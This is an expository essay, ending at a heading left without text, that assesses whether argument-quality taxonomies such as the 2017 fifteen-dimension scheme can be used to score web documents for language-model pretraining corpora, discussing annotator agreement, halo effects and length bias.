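# Argument quality taxonomies as rubrics for scoring whole web documents

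## Arguments, documents and scoring rubrics

Computational argumentation is the branch of language technology that finds, analyses and grades arguments in written text. Researchers in this field want software that can judge how good an argument is, so that it can comment on a student's essay or rank better arguments higher in search results. They have developed many rating schemes. Romberg, Maurer and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment*, searched the literature up to August 2024 and counted 103 datasets of argument-quality labels.

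Such schemes might also help people who build language models. A language model first learns from a pretraining corpus, a very large collection of text taken mostly from web pages. Whoever assembles the corpus has to decide which pages to keep, and well-reasoned pages are an obvious choice. The scoring rubric in *CORTEX* (2026), a method for organising web corpora, already gives credit for causal chains, argumentation and step-by-step reasoning. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) scores each page separately for "logicality" and "reasoning". Someone who wants to score millions of web pages this way could invent a rubric, but borrowing one looks attractive because argument researchers have spent years developing definitions and testing them. However, they did that work mostly on other kinds of text. Romberg and colleagues counted 20 datasets that draw on social media, 19 on online debate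 portals and 12 on persuasive essays, compared with seven on news articles and five on general web text.

### A sound argument that may not persuade

An argument is one or more premises offered in support of a conclusion, and its author may leave some of these parts unstated. *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) takes its opening example from a BBC web page on capital punishment. The example sentence gives two premises, that everyone, including murderers, has an inalienable right to life and that executing a person violates that right. It doesn't state the conclusion, that the death penalty is wrong, but readers easily infer it.

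Wachsmuth and colleagues judge the argument's logic sound in the informal sense and its language clear, but the argument can still fail. A reader who has followed a particular murder case closely may reject the first premise. Another may accept both premises but think a different argument should settle the matter.

Argument theory distinguishes three kinds of quality. Cogency is logical quality, which requires premises that are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient for it. A premise is acceptable if the audience could rationally believe it. This is a weaker requirement than truth, which is often impossible to establish for the things people argue about. Effectiveness is rhetorical quality, or how well the text persuades its target audience. Reasonableness is dialectical quality, which requires the text to make an acceptable and sufficient contribution to resolving the issue.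 One part of reasonableness, global sufficiency, is whether the text adequately rebuts the counterarguments that anyone could foresee. The death-penalty sentence would score badly on global sufficiency because it doesn't answer the objection that murderers forfeit their right to life. The 2017 taxonomy subdivides the three qualities, giving fifteen dimensions including the overall score. Researchers still use the three main qualities, and *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) compares arguments on exactly these.

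### Four levels of text, and the web page

These qualities do not all belong to the same stretch of text. Wachsmuth and colleagues distinguish four levels.

| Level | What it is | In the death-penalty case | Qualities usually judged there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument unit | A segment that serves as a premise or a conclusion | "Executing a person violates that right" | Acceptability and relevance of a premise |
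| Argument | Premises and a conclusion, some perhaps unstated | The whole BBC sentence | Cogency |
| Argumentation | Several arguments by one author on one issue | An editorial against capital punishment | Effectiveness, reasonableness |
| Debate | A series of argumentations that respond to each other | A parliamentary debate on abolition | Reasonableness |

In a pretraining corpus, a document is a whole web page as a crawler collected it, whether or not it contains an argument. It fits none of the four levels exactly. The researchers could pick one sentence from the BBC's page, but a corpus builder gets everything on the page. A newspaper's opinion piece comes close to argumentation, and a forum thread comes close to a debate. A news report may set out two politicians' arguments without the reporter making any. A product page may spend nine paragraphs on description and one on why the reader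 should buy. Many pages contain no argument. When Li and colleagues looked for duplicates in their crawl, they found families of near-identical pages, such as tax-rate calculators for different jurisdictions. Some of these families contained hundreds of thousands of documents.

Cogency is a property of a single argument, so even a page full of arguments is hard to score. If a page contains one cogent argument, one weak one and one fallacy, somebody has to decide whether the page's score is the average, the best, the worst or a general impression. Judging the two higher qualities also requires knowing the issue and the audience. A debate portal prints the issue above every post, but a rater of crawled pages often has to guess it.

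### Theory-based and practical schemes

Existing schemes are either theory-based or practical. A theory-based scheme takes its dimensions from argumentation theory, as the 2017 taxonomy does, and raters usually give each text an absolute score on each dimension. A practical scheme starts from a task, and raters answer one question, such as which of two arguments is more convincing or whether an argument would be usable in a speech. Lauscher, Ng and colleagues (2020), in *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic*, attribute the popularity of practical schemes partly to how easily researchers can collect the labels from crowd workers, who are untrained people paid per task over the internet.

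Practitioners have objected that theoretical dimensions are too hard to apply to real arguments, and that comparing two arguments is much easier than grading one. In a 2016 study by Ivan Habernal and Iryna Gurevych, crowd workers compared two texts from a debate portal that both defend working for the common good over personal pursuits. One text cites Thomas Edison, George Washington and Martin Luther King as people who changed the world that way and are honoured for it. The argument in the other is that it is better to give than to receive, with little else added. The workers found the first text more convincing, and explained that it was more credible and better thought through. These reasons are close to what theorists mean by cogency, a term the workers had not been given.

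*Argumentation Quality Assessment* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) tested how far the two families agree, using 736 such pairs that also had expert scores on all fifteen dimensions. It checked whether the argument that the crowd preferred also had the higher expert score, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. The correlation was highest for overall quality (0.64) and lowest for emotional appeal (0.38), so the practical question picks out much the same texts as the theory does. In the same data, when workers complained that an argument was off topic, its scores fell equally on relevance to the conclusion and relevance to the debate (0.95 for both), which suggests that raters cannot easily keep those two dimensions apart.

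Practical and theory-based schemes each have a drawback for corpus builders. Nobody can compare billions of pages in pairs, so a practical scheme is useful only if it can judge one text at a time. A theory-based scheme can do this but sets a high standard. According to the survey *Argument Quality Assessment in the Age of Instruction-Following Large Language Models* (2024), about two-thirds of the work on notions of quality describes what an argument should ideally be, and the rest describes what it should at least achieve or avoid. Filtering a corpus is arguably closer to checking these minimum requirements.

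### Measuring agreement

If two careful readers score the same page differently, it is unclear what a program should learn from them. Researchers therefore report annotator agreement corrected for chance, because two people who tick boxes at random will often tick the same one.

Suppose Ann and Ben each read 100 pages and decide whether each is well reasoned. Both say yes to 30 pages and both say no to 40. On 10 pages only Ann says yes, and on 20 only Ben does. They agree on 70 pages, or 0.70. Ann said yes 40% of the time and Ben 50%, so by chance alone both would say yes on 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20 of the pages and both no on 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30, which makes 0.50. Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of what was possible beyond chance:

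κ = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

Krippendorff's alpha measures the same thing using disagreement. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines it as one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. Ann and Ben disagree on 0.30 of the pages. Together they made 200 judgements, 90 yes and 110 no. Two judgements drawn at random from that pool would differ about 0.497 of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.30/0.497, again about 0.40. Alpha is the more common choice for argument ratings because it works with any number of raters, with missing answers and with ordered scales, where a 1 against a 3 counts as a larger disagreement than a 2 against a 3. For both statistics, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

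The correction for chance agreement lowers the score most when a quality is rare. If Ann and Ben each say yes to 6 pages in 100, and only 2 pages get a yes from both, they agree on 92 pages, yet kappa is only 0.29. High raw agreement on a rare quality, such as the rebuttal of counterarguments, may mostly reflect how often both raters said no.

Social scientists commonly rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80, draw tentative conclusions down to about 0.67 and discard anything lower. Argument ratings rarely come near either threshold. In the 2017 taxonomy study, the best-matching pair among three experts reached between 0.26 and 0.51, depending on the dimension. Lauscher and colleagues describe a forum post in favour of censorship, quite possibly ironic, that three trained linguists rated 1, 5 and 2 out of 5 for effectiveness. Romberg and colleagues report that the field accepts moderate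 agreement as normal and attributes it to the subjective nature of the task. But subjectivity cannot be the whole explanation. For *What Pulls the Strings?* (2025), a study of usability discussions in open-source software, two researchers rewrote the 2017 definitions as a codebook for those discussions, and average kappa was 0.77. A tight codebook for a narrow kind of text evidently helps a good deal, but a web crawl contains an extremely wide range of texts.

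Pearson correlation, another common statistic, measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together along a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. It does not measure agreement, since a rater who always scores one point lower than a colleague still correlates perfectly with her.

### How a corpus gets its scores

Scoring a corpus usually takes two models. Someone writes a rubric, and an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to apply it, scores a sample of pages. A much smaller classifier then learns to reproduce those scores and rates the whole corpus. Li and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o label 500,000 sampled documents, trained a 300-million-parameter model on the labels, and used it to give billions of pages nine quality scores each. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) describes the same procedure for a Hindi corpus, with 320,000 labelled documents. The builder then discards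 pages below some cut-off or samples the high-scoring ones more often. The judge's ratings serve the role that human ratings have in argument research, so the classifier also learns any mistake the judge makes consistently.

### Four tests for a borrowed scheme

A scheme written for short arguments has to pass four tests before it is much use on crawled pages. The first is whether it applies to the text at all. In the 2017 study, three annotators decided whether each text was argumentative before rating it, and all three agreed that 304 of the 320 were. Those texts came from a debate portal, where people go to argue. On a crawl, the same check would reject a large share of the pages. Without it, even pages that contain no argument, such as a tax calculator, would need a cogency score.

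The scheme also needs raters who agree. Romberg and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement about arguments is legitimate, and that datasets should preserve it instead of averaging it away. That is a fair point about persuasion, which depends on the reader, but it doesn't much help a corpus builder, who has to decide whether to keep each page.

A score also has to measure the quality it is named after. Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) complain in *propella-1* that the single quality scores common in corpus building lump several qualities together. But scoring each quality separately does not guarantee that the scores measure different things. Li and colleagues describe their nine marks as highly independent, yet in their own figures logicality has a Pearson correlation of 0.66 with writing quality and 0.61 with coherence. Clear writers may reason better, or the judge may be mistaking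 polish for logic, and the correlations alone cannot settle which. The scores may also simply track length, which is easy to check against a length baseline, the correlation between a text's character count and human scores.

The last consideration is cost. Crowd workers in Wachsmuth and colleagues' comparison of theory and practice earned $0.10 per rating, with ten ratings per argument, so human scores cost at least a dollar per text. An LLM judge is far cheaper but still too expensive to run on everything. *LittleLearner* (2026) puts the cost of labelling all of FineWeb-Edu, a widely used corpus of educational web pages, at about $46 million. Small classifiers make scoring at this scale feasible. The one used for *Gaperon* (2025), a family of French and English language models, processed 6.5 billion documents in roughly 2,800 GPU hours.

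Faster scorers can detect less. For *MoganBert-TR* (2026), a Turkish language model, the developers first trained a mid-sized classifier that matched the LLM judge's exact score on 70.7% of documents but handled only about 96 documents a second, a rate at which a billion pages take four months. They replaced it with a far simpler model that handles about 8,880 a second, enough for a billion pages in a day and a half. The two models agreed on whether to keep or discard a page 94.4% of the time, but on the original scale of 0 to 5, a model of the simpler type had reached about 54% accuracy. The simpler model works from words and short runs of words, which is enough to recognise a gambling advertisement. But it captures very little of how whole sentences relate to each other, which is needed to judge whether a premise supports a conclusion.

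## The fifteen-dimension taxonomy and its 304 test arguments

The taxonomy of Wachsmuth and colleagues has raters judge fifteen qualities of argumentation, including whether a premise supports its conclusion. Romberg and colleagues call it the most commonly adopted scheme in the field. It grew out of a seminar on debating technologies at Dagstuhl, a German conference centre for computer science. In 1995 the argumentation scholars Daniel O'Keefe and Sally Jackson had complained that nobody had a general idea of what makes argumentation good, or clear definitions of its dimensions, and the seminar group thought this was still true. The group therefore collected the quality terms that theorists already used instead of proposing a new theory. According to Wachsmuth's lecture slides, *Assessment of the Quality of Argumentation* (2019), its rules were to prefer terms from theory, accepted terms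 and general terms over special ones, and to choose one name where writers had used several.

### Informal logic, Aristotle and the critical discussion

The logical dimensions come from informal logic. In formal logic, an argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them with certainty. *The Shift from Logic to Dialectic in Argumentation Theory* (Ivanova and Gubelmann, 2025) describes how some scholars grew dissatisfied with this ideal after the Second World War. Arguing that all cats are mammals because all cats are mammals is sound, but it will convince nobody. It is also reasonable to infer from an "organic" sticker that an orange carries fewer pesticides, although the conclusion isn't certain because the sticker may be on the wrong orange. Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair, Trudy Govier, and Edward Damer therefore replaced soundness with cogency, which has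 three conditions. Each became a sub-dimension in the taxonomy.

The taxonomy's rhetorical dimension, effectiveness, draws on Aristotle, who named three means of persuasion: logos (the argument itself), ethos (the speaker's credibility) and pathos (the feelings the speech arouses). He also discussed style and the order of the parts. Ethos became credibility, pathos became emotional appeal, style became clarity and appropriateness, and order became arrangement. Wachsmuth and colleagues matched logos with cogency, a separate dimension, and they admit that this departs slightly from theory. The five sub-dimensions of effectiveness therefore leave out the persuasion that comes from having a good argument, and this omission is visible in the scores discussed later.

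The dialectical dimensions come mainly from Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst. Their theory, pragma-dialectics, treats argumentation as a critical discussion in which people try to settle a difference of opinion on its merits. A reasonable contribution must be acceptable to the whole audience and help solve the problem. These requirements became global acceptability and global relevance. Global sufficiency, the rebuttal of counterarguments, comes from other authors. Blair had pointed out that a claim may face infinitely many objections, yet if an author can leave some unanswered, any line between enough support and too little seems arbitrary. The taxonomy follows Damer's more relaxed view that an author needs to answer only the objections that one can anticipate.

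The three main qualities build on each other. A cogent argument is more likely to persuade, and both cogency and effectiveness contribute to reasonableness. Ivanova and Gubelmann argue that the three logical conditions, acceptability, relevance and sufficiency, belong to dialectic because each depends on who is judging the premises. Readers who distrust the food industry will find the sticker on the orange insufficient, or even irrelevant, and we can't tell from the argument's form whether they are right. If Ivanova and Gubelmann are correct, a cogency score always presupposes a reader, and a rubric cannot provide an objective mark for logic. Wachsmuth and colleagues partly agree, since they call acceptability the more dialectical of the three conditions and place it next to the dialectical dimensions in their diagram.

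### The definitions, and which ones are easy to confuse

The table paraphrases all fifteen definitions. The last column gives the stretch of text to which theorists usually apply each one.

| Dimension | A text does well if | Usual level |
|---|---|---|
| **Cogency** | its premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient for it | Argument |
| Local acceptability | a reader could rationally believe the premise | Premise or argument |
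| Local relevance | the premise counts for or against the conclusion | Premise or argument |
| Local sufficiency | the premises together make it rational to draw the conclusion | Argument |
| **Effectiveness** | it wins the target audience over to the author's stance, or confirms those who already share it | Argument or argumentation |
| Credibility | the way the author argues makes the author worth believing | Argumentation |
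| Emotional appeal | it arouses feelings that open the audience to the arguments | Argumentation |
| Clarity | the language is correct, largely unambiguous and no more complex than necessary, and the text stays on the issue | Argumentation |
| Appropriateness | the wording suits the weight of the issue and supports credibility and feeling | Argumentation |
| Arrangement | the issue, the arguments and the conclusion come in the right order | Argumentation |
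| **Reasonableness** | it contributes enough to resolving the issue, in a way the audience accepts | Argumentation or debate |
| Global acceptability | the audience accepts both the use of these arguments and the manner of stating them | Argument or argumentation |
| Global relevance | it offers arguments or other information that help to reach a final conclusion on the issue | Argument or argumentation |
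| Global sufficiency | it adequately rebuts the counterarguments that one can anticipate | Argumentation or debate |
| **Overall quality** | the rater, weighing everything, thinks it good | Whole text |

"Local" means within one argument, and "global" means with regard to the whole issue. In a debate on whether to ban plastic water bottles, someone might argue that bottled water costs too much because it is only filtered tap water. The premise bears directly on the conclusion, so its local relevance is high, but price matters little to whether the bottles should be banned, so its global relevance is low. Local relevance can also be low while global relevance is high. A bare set of recycling figures has no conclusion, but it might help a lot to settle the debate, and the definition of global relevance explicitly allows for "other information".

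Ten surveys of littered beaches would be locally sufficient for the conclusion that plastic bottles pollute. They would add nothing to global sufficiency, because an opponent will ask what people should drink after a hurricane, and the surveys wouldn't help answer that. Similarly, a well-known statistic in the middle of a string of insults is locally acceptable because readers can believe it, but globally unacceptable because few audiences would tolerate the way the author presents it.

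Credibility and local acceptability both concern belief, but credibility is a judgment about the author, while local acceptability is a judgment about a premise. A careful writer whom readers trust can still assert something that nobody should believe, and an anonymous rant may contain a well-known fact. Raters don't have to know who the author is, because credibility is defined only by how the author comes across in the text.

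Some of the rhetorical definitions overlap by design. Clarity includes staying on the issue, which is close to global relevance, and appropriateness is close to global acceptability, because readers often object to an argument's tone. *Modeling Appropriate Language in Argumentation* (2023) later broke appropriateness down into more specific flaws, including toxic emotions and missing commitment. Emotional appeal measures whether the feelings help, not how emotional a text is. In practice, raters gave the middle score to posts that made no use of emotion.

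Because effectiveness and reasonableness usually apply to a whole argumentation, they should suit longer texts better than cogency does. Ivanova and Gubelmann hold that nobody can judge an isolated argument dialectically, because its dialectical value depends on which opponent it has to win over. This objection applies less to debate-portal posts, since each comes with a stated issue and a side.

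### Strength, convincingness, fallacies and deliberation

Wachsmuth and colleagues left several familiar terms out of the taxonomy. They dropped "strength" because people disagree about what it means. The philosopher Chaïm Perelman and his co-author Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca had already asked whether a strong argument is one that persuades its audience or one that should. The taxonomy covers the first meaning under effectiveness and the second under cogency.

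The decision to omit convincingness was harder. Perelman distinguished persuasive argumentation, which aims at a particular audience, from convincing argumentation, which aims at all reasonable beings. Van Eemeren questioned whether anyone can persuade such a universal audience, or needs to. Without a universal audience, convincingness is hard to distinguish from effectiveness. The texts in the test corpus nevertheless came from a dataset of convincingness judgements. Wachsmuth and colleagues regard those judgements as measures of effectiveness, since they record which text particular crowd workers preferred.

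The taxonomy also has no separate score for fallaciousness. Damer held that every fallacy violates at least one of the conditions of a good argument, so a separate score would penalise the same fault twice. Without one, though, the rater has to work out which dimension a given fallacy damages. When Romberg and colleagues sorted published datasets into the taxonomy, fallacies were a clear source of disagreement, because an error in reasoning can affect any of the dimensions. A list of named fallacies might also suit a filter better than fifteen ideals, since a filter is mostly used to find faults.

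The taxonomy excludes deliberative quality, which includes participation and mutual respect, because it concerns how a group makes decisions more than how well anyone argues. Romberg and colleagues later followed a 2021 proposal and instead added deliberative norms as a fourth main category, with entries such as civility, interactivity and reference to the common good. Another entry, equality of opportunity to take part, appears in none of the 103 datasets they reviewed. It would be hard to rate from a text because people who had no chance to speak are missing from it.

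### Three raters and 320 posts

To test the taxonomy, Wachsmuth and colleagues needed texts of mixed quality. Habernal and Gurevych had ranked 25 to 35 debate-portal posts for each side of 16 issues, such as evolution against creation. Wachsmuth's group took the top five posts from each side's ranking and sampled five more from the rest, for a total of 320 posts (16 issues × 2 sides × 10 posts).

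In a trial run, seven of the paper's authors scored 20 online comments on all fifteen dimensions and agreed poorly, with an alpha of at most 0.22 on any dimension. The three raters who agreed best on each dimension had alphas ranging from 0.23 for clarity to 0.60 for credibility. With 35 possible trios and only 20 comments, some of that improvement must be luck, and credibility did not come near 0.60 again in the final corpus. The group discussed the results, rewrote the guidelines at some length, and cut the scale from four points to three because raters had rarely used the two ends.

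Three of the seven, picked for their availability, then scored the posts in the corpus from 1 (low) to 3 (high). The figures below cover the 304 posts that all three accepted as argumentative. Raters could also answer "cannot judge", but did so only once in more than 14,000 judgements. The guidelines are public, and the second version of the data release, *Dagstuhl-15512-ArgQuality* (2017), includes each rater's own scores as well as the combined ones. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (2024) later reused the scores to test language models as raters.

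In the table, the majority score is the one that at least two raters gave, or 2 where all three differed.

| Dimension | Majority score 1 / 2 / 3 | Alpha, best pair | All three agree | At least two agree | Correlation with overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cogency** | 150 / 131 / 23 | 0.44 | 40.1% | 91.8% | 0.84 |
| Local acceptability | 84 / 169 / 51 | 0.46 | 27.0% | 90.8% | 0.66 |
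| Local relevance | 25 / 155 / 124 | 0.47 | 32.6% | 92.4% | 0.61 |
| Local sufficiency | 172 / 119 / 13 | 0.44 | 37.2% | 92.8% | 0.74 |
| **Effectiveness** | 184 / 111 / 9 | 0.45 | 42.1% | 94.4% | 0.81 |
| Credibility | 99 / 199 / 6 | 0.37 | 37.8% | 95.7% | 0.52 |
| Emotional appeal | 48 / 235 / 21 | 0.26 | 42.8% | 94.4% | 0.30 |
| Clarity | 42 / 191 / 71 | 0.35 | 29.3% | 89.8% | 0.45 |
| Appropriateness | 43 / 196 / 65 | 0.36 | 17.4% | 87.5% | 0.42 |
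| Arrangement | 91 / 189 / 24 | 0.39 | 26.6% | 93.4% | 0.59 |
| **Reasonableness** | 126 / 159 / 19 | 0.50 | 41.4% | 95.7% | 0.86 |
| Global acceptability | 88 / 161 / 55 | 0.44 | 31.6% | 95.4% | 0.71 |
| Global relevance | 69 / 167 / 68 | 0.42 | 21.7% | 90.1% | 0.70 |
| Global sufficiency | 231 / 72 / 1 | 0.27 | 44.7% | 98.0% | 0.68 |
| **Overall quality** | 152 / 128 / 24 | 0.51 | 44.1% | 94.4% | – |

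### Why 98% agreement can mean very little

Majority agreement in the corpus ranges from 87.5% to 98%. Wachsmuth and colleagues take these high figures as a sign that the corpus is fit for use, but they are much weaker evidence than they seem. If three raters scored at random on a three-point scale, all three scores would differ in only six of the 27 possible combinations, so at least two raters would agree 78% of the time.

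Lopsided scores raise the chance level further. For global sufficiency, 76% of the majority scores are 1. If three raters assigned scores in those proportions without reading the texts, at least two would match in about 99.6% of cases and all three in about 45%. The actual figures are 98.0% and 44.7%. This estimate is rough, because individual raters spread their scores more widely than the majority does, and the best pair's alpha of 0.27 shows some agreement beyond chance. The same calculation for overall quality predicts full agreement in about 20% of cases, but the actual figure is 44.1%. Although the two dimensions have nearly identical rates of full agreement, chance could explain nearly all of it for global sufficiency and much less of it for overall quality. The alphas reflect this difference, at 0.27 for global sufficiency and 0.51 for overall quality.

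Each alpha comes from the two raters who agreed most on that dimension, so a figure for all three would usually be lower. Appropriateness shows how much the third rater can matter. Its best pair reached an alpha of 0.36, not far below the other dimensions, but all three raters agreed on only 17.4% of the texts, less than the roughly 28% that the same chance calculation predicts. At least one rater must have used the scale quite differently from the others.

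Gienapp, Stein and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Pairwise Annotation of Argument Quality*, read the low alphas as evidence that even experts cannot reliably judge argument quality, and attribute much of the problem to the rating scale. Raters who see one text at a time each have to decide what "medium" means, and they decide differently. The study instead had crowd workers compare texts in pairs, separately for logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality, and computed scores from the wins and losses. Comparing every pair takes many judgements, but in tests on existing data, a well-chosen 14% of them gave a ranking that correlated at 0.92 with the ranking from the full set. This makes the method practical for producing the human-rated sample against which a corpus builder checks a judge.

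### Two posts about plastic bottles

Wachsmuth and colleagues print two posts of about a hundred words each on whether to ban plastic water bottles, with every rater's scores. One writer supports a ban, arguing that bottles pollute the land, that they are unnecessary because the water in them is only filtered tap water, and that big companies get "1000% of the profit". This writer makes an exception for emergencies such as Hurricane Katrina, when people had no tap water. The other writer opposes a ban, arguing that Americans spend billions on bottled water and that a ban would hurt a struggling economy, including the firms that make the plastic and the advertising. This writer adds that compostable bottles are coming onto the market, that bottled water has a better safety record than municipal water, and that its health risks are easier to trace, and ends with two links.

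Here are some of the scores, in the order rater A, rater B, rater C.

| Dimension | Post for the ban | Post against the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Cogency | 3, 2, 2 | 3, 2, 3 |
| Local acceptability | 3, 2, 3 | 3, 3, 3 |
| Effectiveness | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 2, 3 |
| Emotional appeal | 3, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 1 |
| Arrangement | 3, 1, 3 | 3, 2, 3 |
| Global sufficiency | 2, 1, 2 | 3, 2, 3 |
| Overall quality | 3, 2, 3 | 3, 3, 3 |

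Both posts have a majority score of 3 for overall quality, which only 24 of the 304 achieved. The post for the ban is clumsy, and its figure for profits makes no sense, yet two of the three raters gave it the top score for the acceptability of its premises. A 3 evidently means good by the standards of a debate portal. The same rater would probably score that post lower after reading newspaper editorials, and a judge trained on this corpus would probably score the rest of the web generously.

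Each post also contains several arguments. The post against a ban makes arguments about the economy, compostable plastic and public health, which could differ in cogency, but the raters gave the whole post a single cogency score. The corpus is therefore a precedent for scoring the logic of a text with more than one argument, but it provides no method for combining judgments of the individual arguments.

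The post against the ban is the only text in the corpus with a majority score of 3 for global sufficiency. Its main rebuttal is one sentence, which answers the obvious objection about pollution by saying that compostable bottles are on their way. It doesn't discuss how soon, at what cost or whether people would compost them. Rater B gave the post a 2, which seems fair. The majority gave the post for the ban a 2 for conceding the case of emergencies.

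Only 72 other posts got a medium score, and 231 got the lowest. Wachsmuth and colleagues attribute this to how few of the texts contain any rebuttal. A program can hardly learn what a good rebuttal looks like from this corpus, which has only one example. A program that gave every post a 1 would match the majority score 76% of the time.

### Three qualities or one impression

Scores on the three main dimensions seldom diverge, though they sometimes should if the dimensions measure different things. Cogency correlates with effectiveness at 0.81 and with reasonableness at 0.78, and effectiveness correlates with reasonableness at 0.75. All three correlate with overall quality at more than 0.80.

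The dimensions may correlate because the qualities really do go together. In theory they should, because a cogent argument has a better chance of persuading, and an argument that is neither cogent nor persuasive will not do much to resolve a dispute. Wachsmuth and colleagues read the correlations this way, as first evidence that the taxonomy is adequate. The correlations could also come from a halo effect, in which a rater forms one impression of a post and scores every dimension to match. Rater A gave the post for the ban a 3 on thirteen of the fifteen dimensions, and gave the post against it a 3 on fourteen.

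The correlations partly support both sides. They are too uneven for a pure halo effect, which would lift every dimension about equally. Appropriateness correlates at only 0.20 with global relevance and with global sufficiency, and emotional appeal correlates at no more than 0.37 with any other dimension. That last figure is hard to interpret because 235 posts have the middle score for emotional appeal, which leaves little variation to correlate. Local and global versions of the same quality also correlate as one would hope, at 0.75 for acceptability, 0.68 for relevance and 0.74 for sufficiency.

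However, the correlations were computed for each rater separately and then averaged, so they show how closely a rater's scores on one dimension match the same rater's scores on another. Agreement between raters on a single dimension looks weak by comparison, with an alpha of 0.44 for cogency and 0.45 for effectiveness even in the best pair. Alpha and correlation are not directly comparable, but a rater's cogency score for a post seems to predict that rater's effectiveness score better than another rater's effectiveness score does. This would be expected if much of each score were a personal overall impression.

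Effectiveness has the most suspicious correlations. It correlates at 0.73 with local sufficiency and 0.71 with global sufficiency, which belong to other branches of the taxonomy, but among its own five sub-dimensions at only 0.54 with arrangement, 0.48 with credibility, and between 0.31 and 0.35 with the other three. Part of the reason must be the decision to file logos under cogency, which left effectiveness with sub-dimensions that cover style and delivery but not argument. Another part may be that the raters were given no specific audience. A researcher in argumentation who is asked whether a post would persuade unspecified readers may well judge whether it is a good argument instead.

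Settling the matter would require texts that are strong in one quality and weak in another, such as a skilful piece of demagogy or a sound proof that nobody can follow. Few short debate posts are like that, so better statistics on these 304 would not be enough. Even specialists who were only sorting papers had trouble with the finer distinctions. When three members of Romberg's team independently matched ten papers to the categories of their extended taxonomy, their kappa was 1.0 for the logical category as a whole and at least 0.70 for the other main categories, but it averaged only 0.52 across all 23 categories.

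### Untrained raters on the same posts

The three experts had helped write the definitions, so their ratings were not a fair test of whether other people could use them. In their comparison of theory and practice, Wachsmuth and colleagues therefore had 102 crowd workers rate the same 304 posts on the same fifteen dimensions. They combined the ten ratings for each post both by taking the mean and by using MACE, a statistical method that weights each worker's answers by how reliable it estimates the worker to be.

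The crowd's mean scores agreed with the experts' mean scores at an alpha of 0.54 for appropriateness and global acceptability, 0.43 for overall quality, 0.27 for cogency, 0.13 for effectiveness and −0.17 for global sufficiency. A negative alpha means the two sides disagreed more than chance would predict. Wachsmuth and colleagues conclude that the crowd handles the scheme almost as well as experts do, which seems too generous. Averaging over ten people removes most of the individual noise, so the crowd's mean should agree with the mean of three experts much better than one expert agrees with another. It agreed only about as well.

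The crowd's leniency probably explains the lowest agreement figures. According to Wachsmuth's slides, the experts' mean scores were lowest for global sufficiency (1.2), effectiveness (1.4) and local sufficiency (1.5). The crowd's mean scores agreed least with the experts' on the same three dimensions. If the crowd gave middling scores where the experts gave 1s, alpha would drop even if both ranked the posts in much the same order. Using MACE, which picks a score from the scale instead of averaging, raised alpha for these dimensions to between 0.19 and 0.31. The crowd also answered "cannot judge" about 4% of the time, most often for global sufficiency.

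The number of raters also matters. When Wachsmuth and colleagues split the ten ratings into two groups of five, one group's mean cogency scores agreed with the experts at 0.38 and the other's at 0.05. They conclude that five ratings per text are too few, that ten might be enough, and that the task needs either simpler or stricter instructions. *Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument Quality Assessment* (2020) repeated the exercise with simpler instructions.

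The same study examines what the experts' scores reflect by comparing them with reasons crowd workers had given in an earlier project for preferring one post to another. When workers called the losing post abusive, it never scored higher than the other post on global acceptability. Complaints that a post was unclear matched lower clarity scores almost as well, with a rank correlation of 0.91. These figures rest on 34 and 18 pairs respectively, and the method inflates correlations for rarer complaints. The most common complaint, a lack of credible evidence, applied to 115 posts but correlated surprisingly weakly with low scores for local acceptability (0.49) and credibility (0.52). The experts apparently accepted a premise if it sounded believable, whether or not the post supported it, which is a serious gap when scoring web pages full of confident, unsourced claims.

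### Predicting the scores from the text alone

Corpus filters use only the text, so it matters how much the text reveals about each dimension. Wachsmuth and Werner (2020), in *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments*, tried to predict all fifteen scores for the 304 posts from the text alone. They described each post by eight groups of features, including its vocabulary, spelling and readability, its use of pronouns and hedges, its links and apparent premises, and its length. They trained a standard regression model on posts about 15 issues and used it to score the posts about the sixteenth, so that it could not benefit from having seen the topic before.

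The error is the average distance between the predicted score and the experts' mean score, on the scale from 1 to 3. Always guessing the average gives an error of 0.45 for overall quality, and the model reduced that to 0.37. For cogency the error fell from 0.44 to 0.37, and for local sufficiency from 0.39 to 0.30, the largest gain. The improvement was statistically significant for eleven dimensions, all except clarity, credibility, emotional appeal and local relevance. These gains are modest, and the model was simple even for 2020, though BERT, an early neural language model, did poorly when tested on so few texts.

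Length accounted for nearly all of the model's predictive power. A model given only length features, such as the number of characters, words and sentences in a post, had an error of 0.36 for overall quality, slightly better than the model with all eight groups of features. Wachsmuth and Werner call this a bias in the corpus that puts the validity of the scores in question, though they add that good argument may need some length. The variation across dimensions partly supports this second explanation. Length reduced the error by 23% for local sufficiency but by only 5% for clarity, and it makes sense that an author needs room to give enough reasons but not to be clear. But the experts may also have scored longer posts higher just for being long, and the data can't separate the two explanations. Removing the length features made almost no difference to the full model, probably because several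 other features, such as the number of spelling errors, also grow with length.

Wachsmuth and Werner then compared the model with the experts by measuring how far each one's scores lay from the majority score, after rounding the model's predictions to whole numbers. The experts have an advantage in this comparison because each expert's own score counts toward the majority. Even so, one expert was further from the majority than the model was on five dimensions, with an error of 0.46 against the model's 0.28 for appropriateness. A second expert was much closer than the model on most dimensions, with an error of 0.14 against 0.36 for overall quality. When they trained the model on one expert's scores at a time, it learned to predict the second expert's scores well but hardly learned the first's. The second expert may have been more consistent, or may have relied more on surface features such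 as length, and Wachsmuth and Werner leave both possibilities open.

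## IBM's one-question scheme

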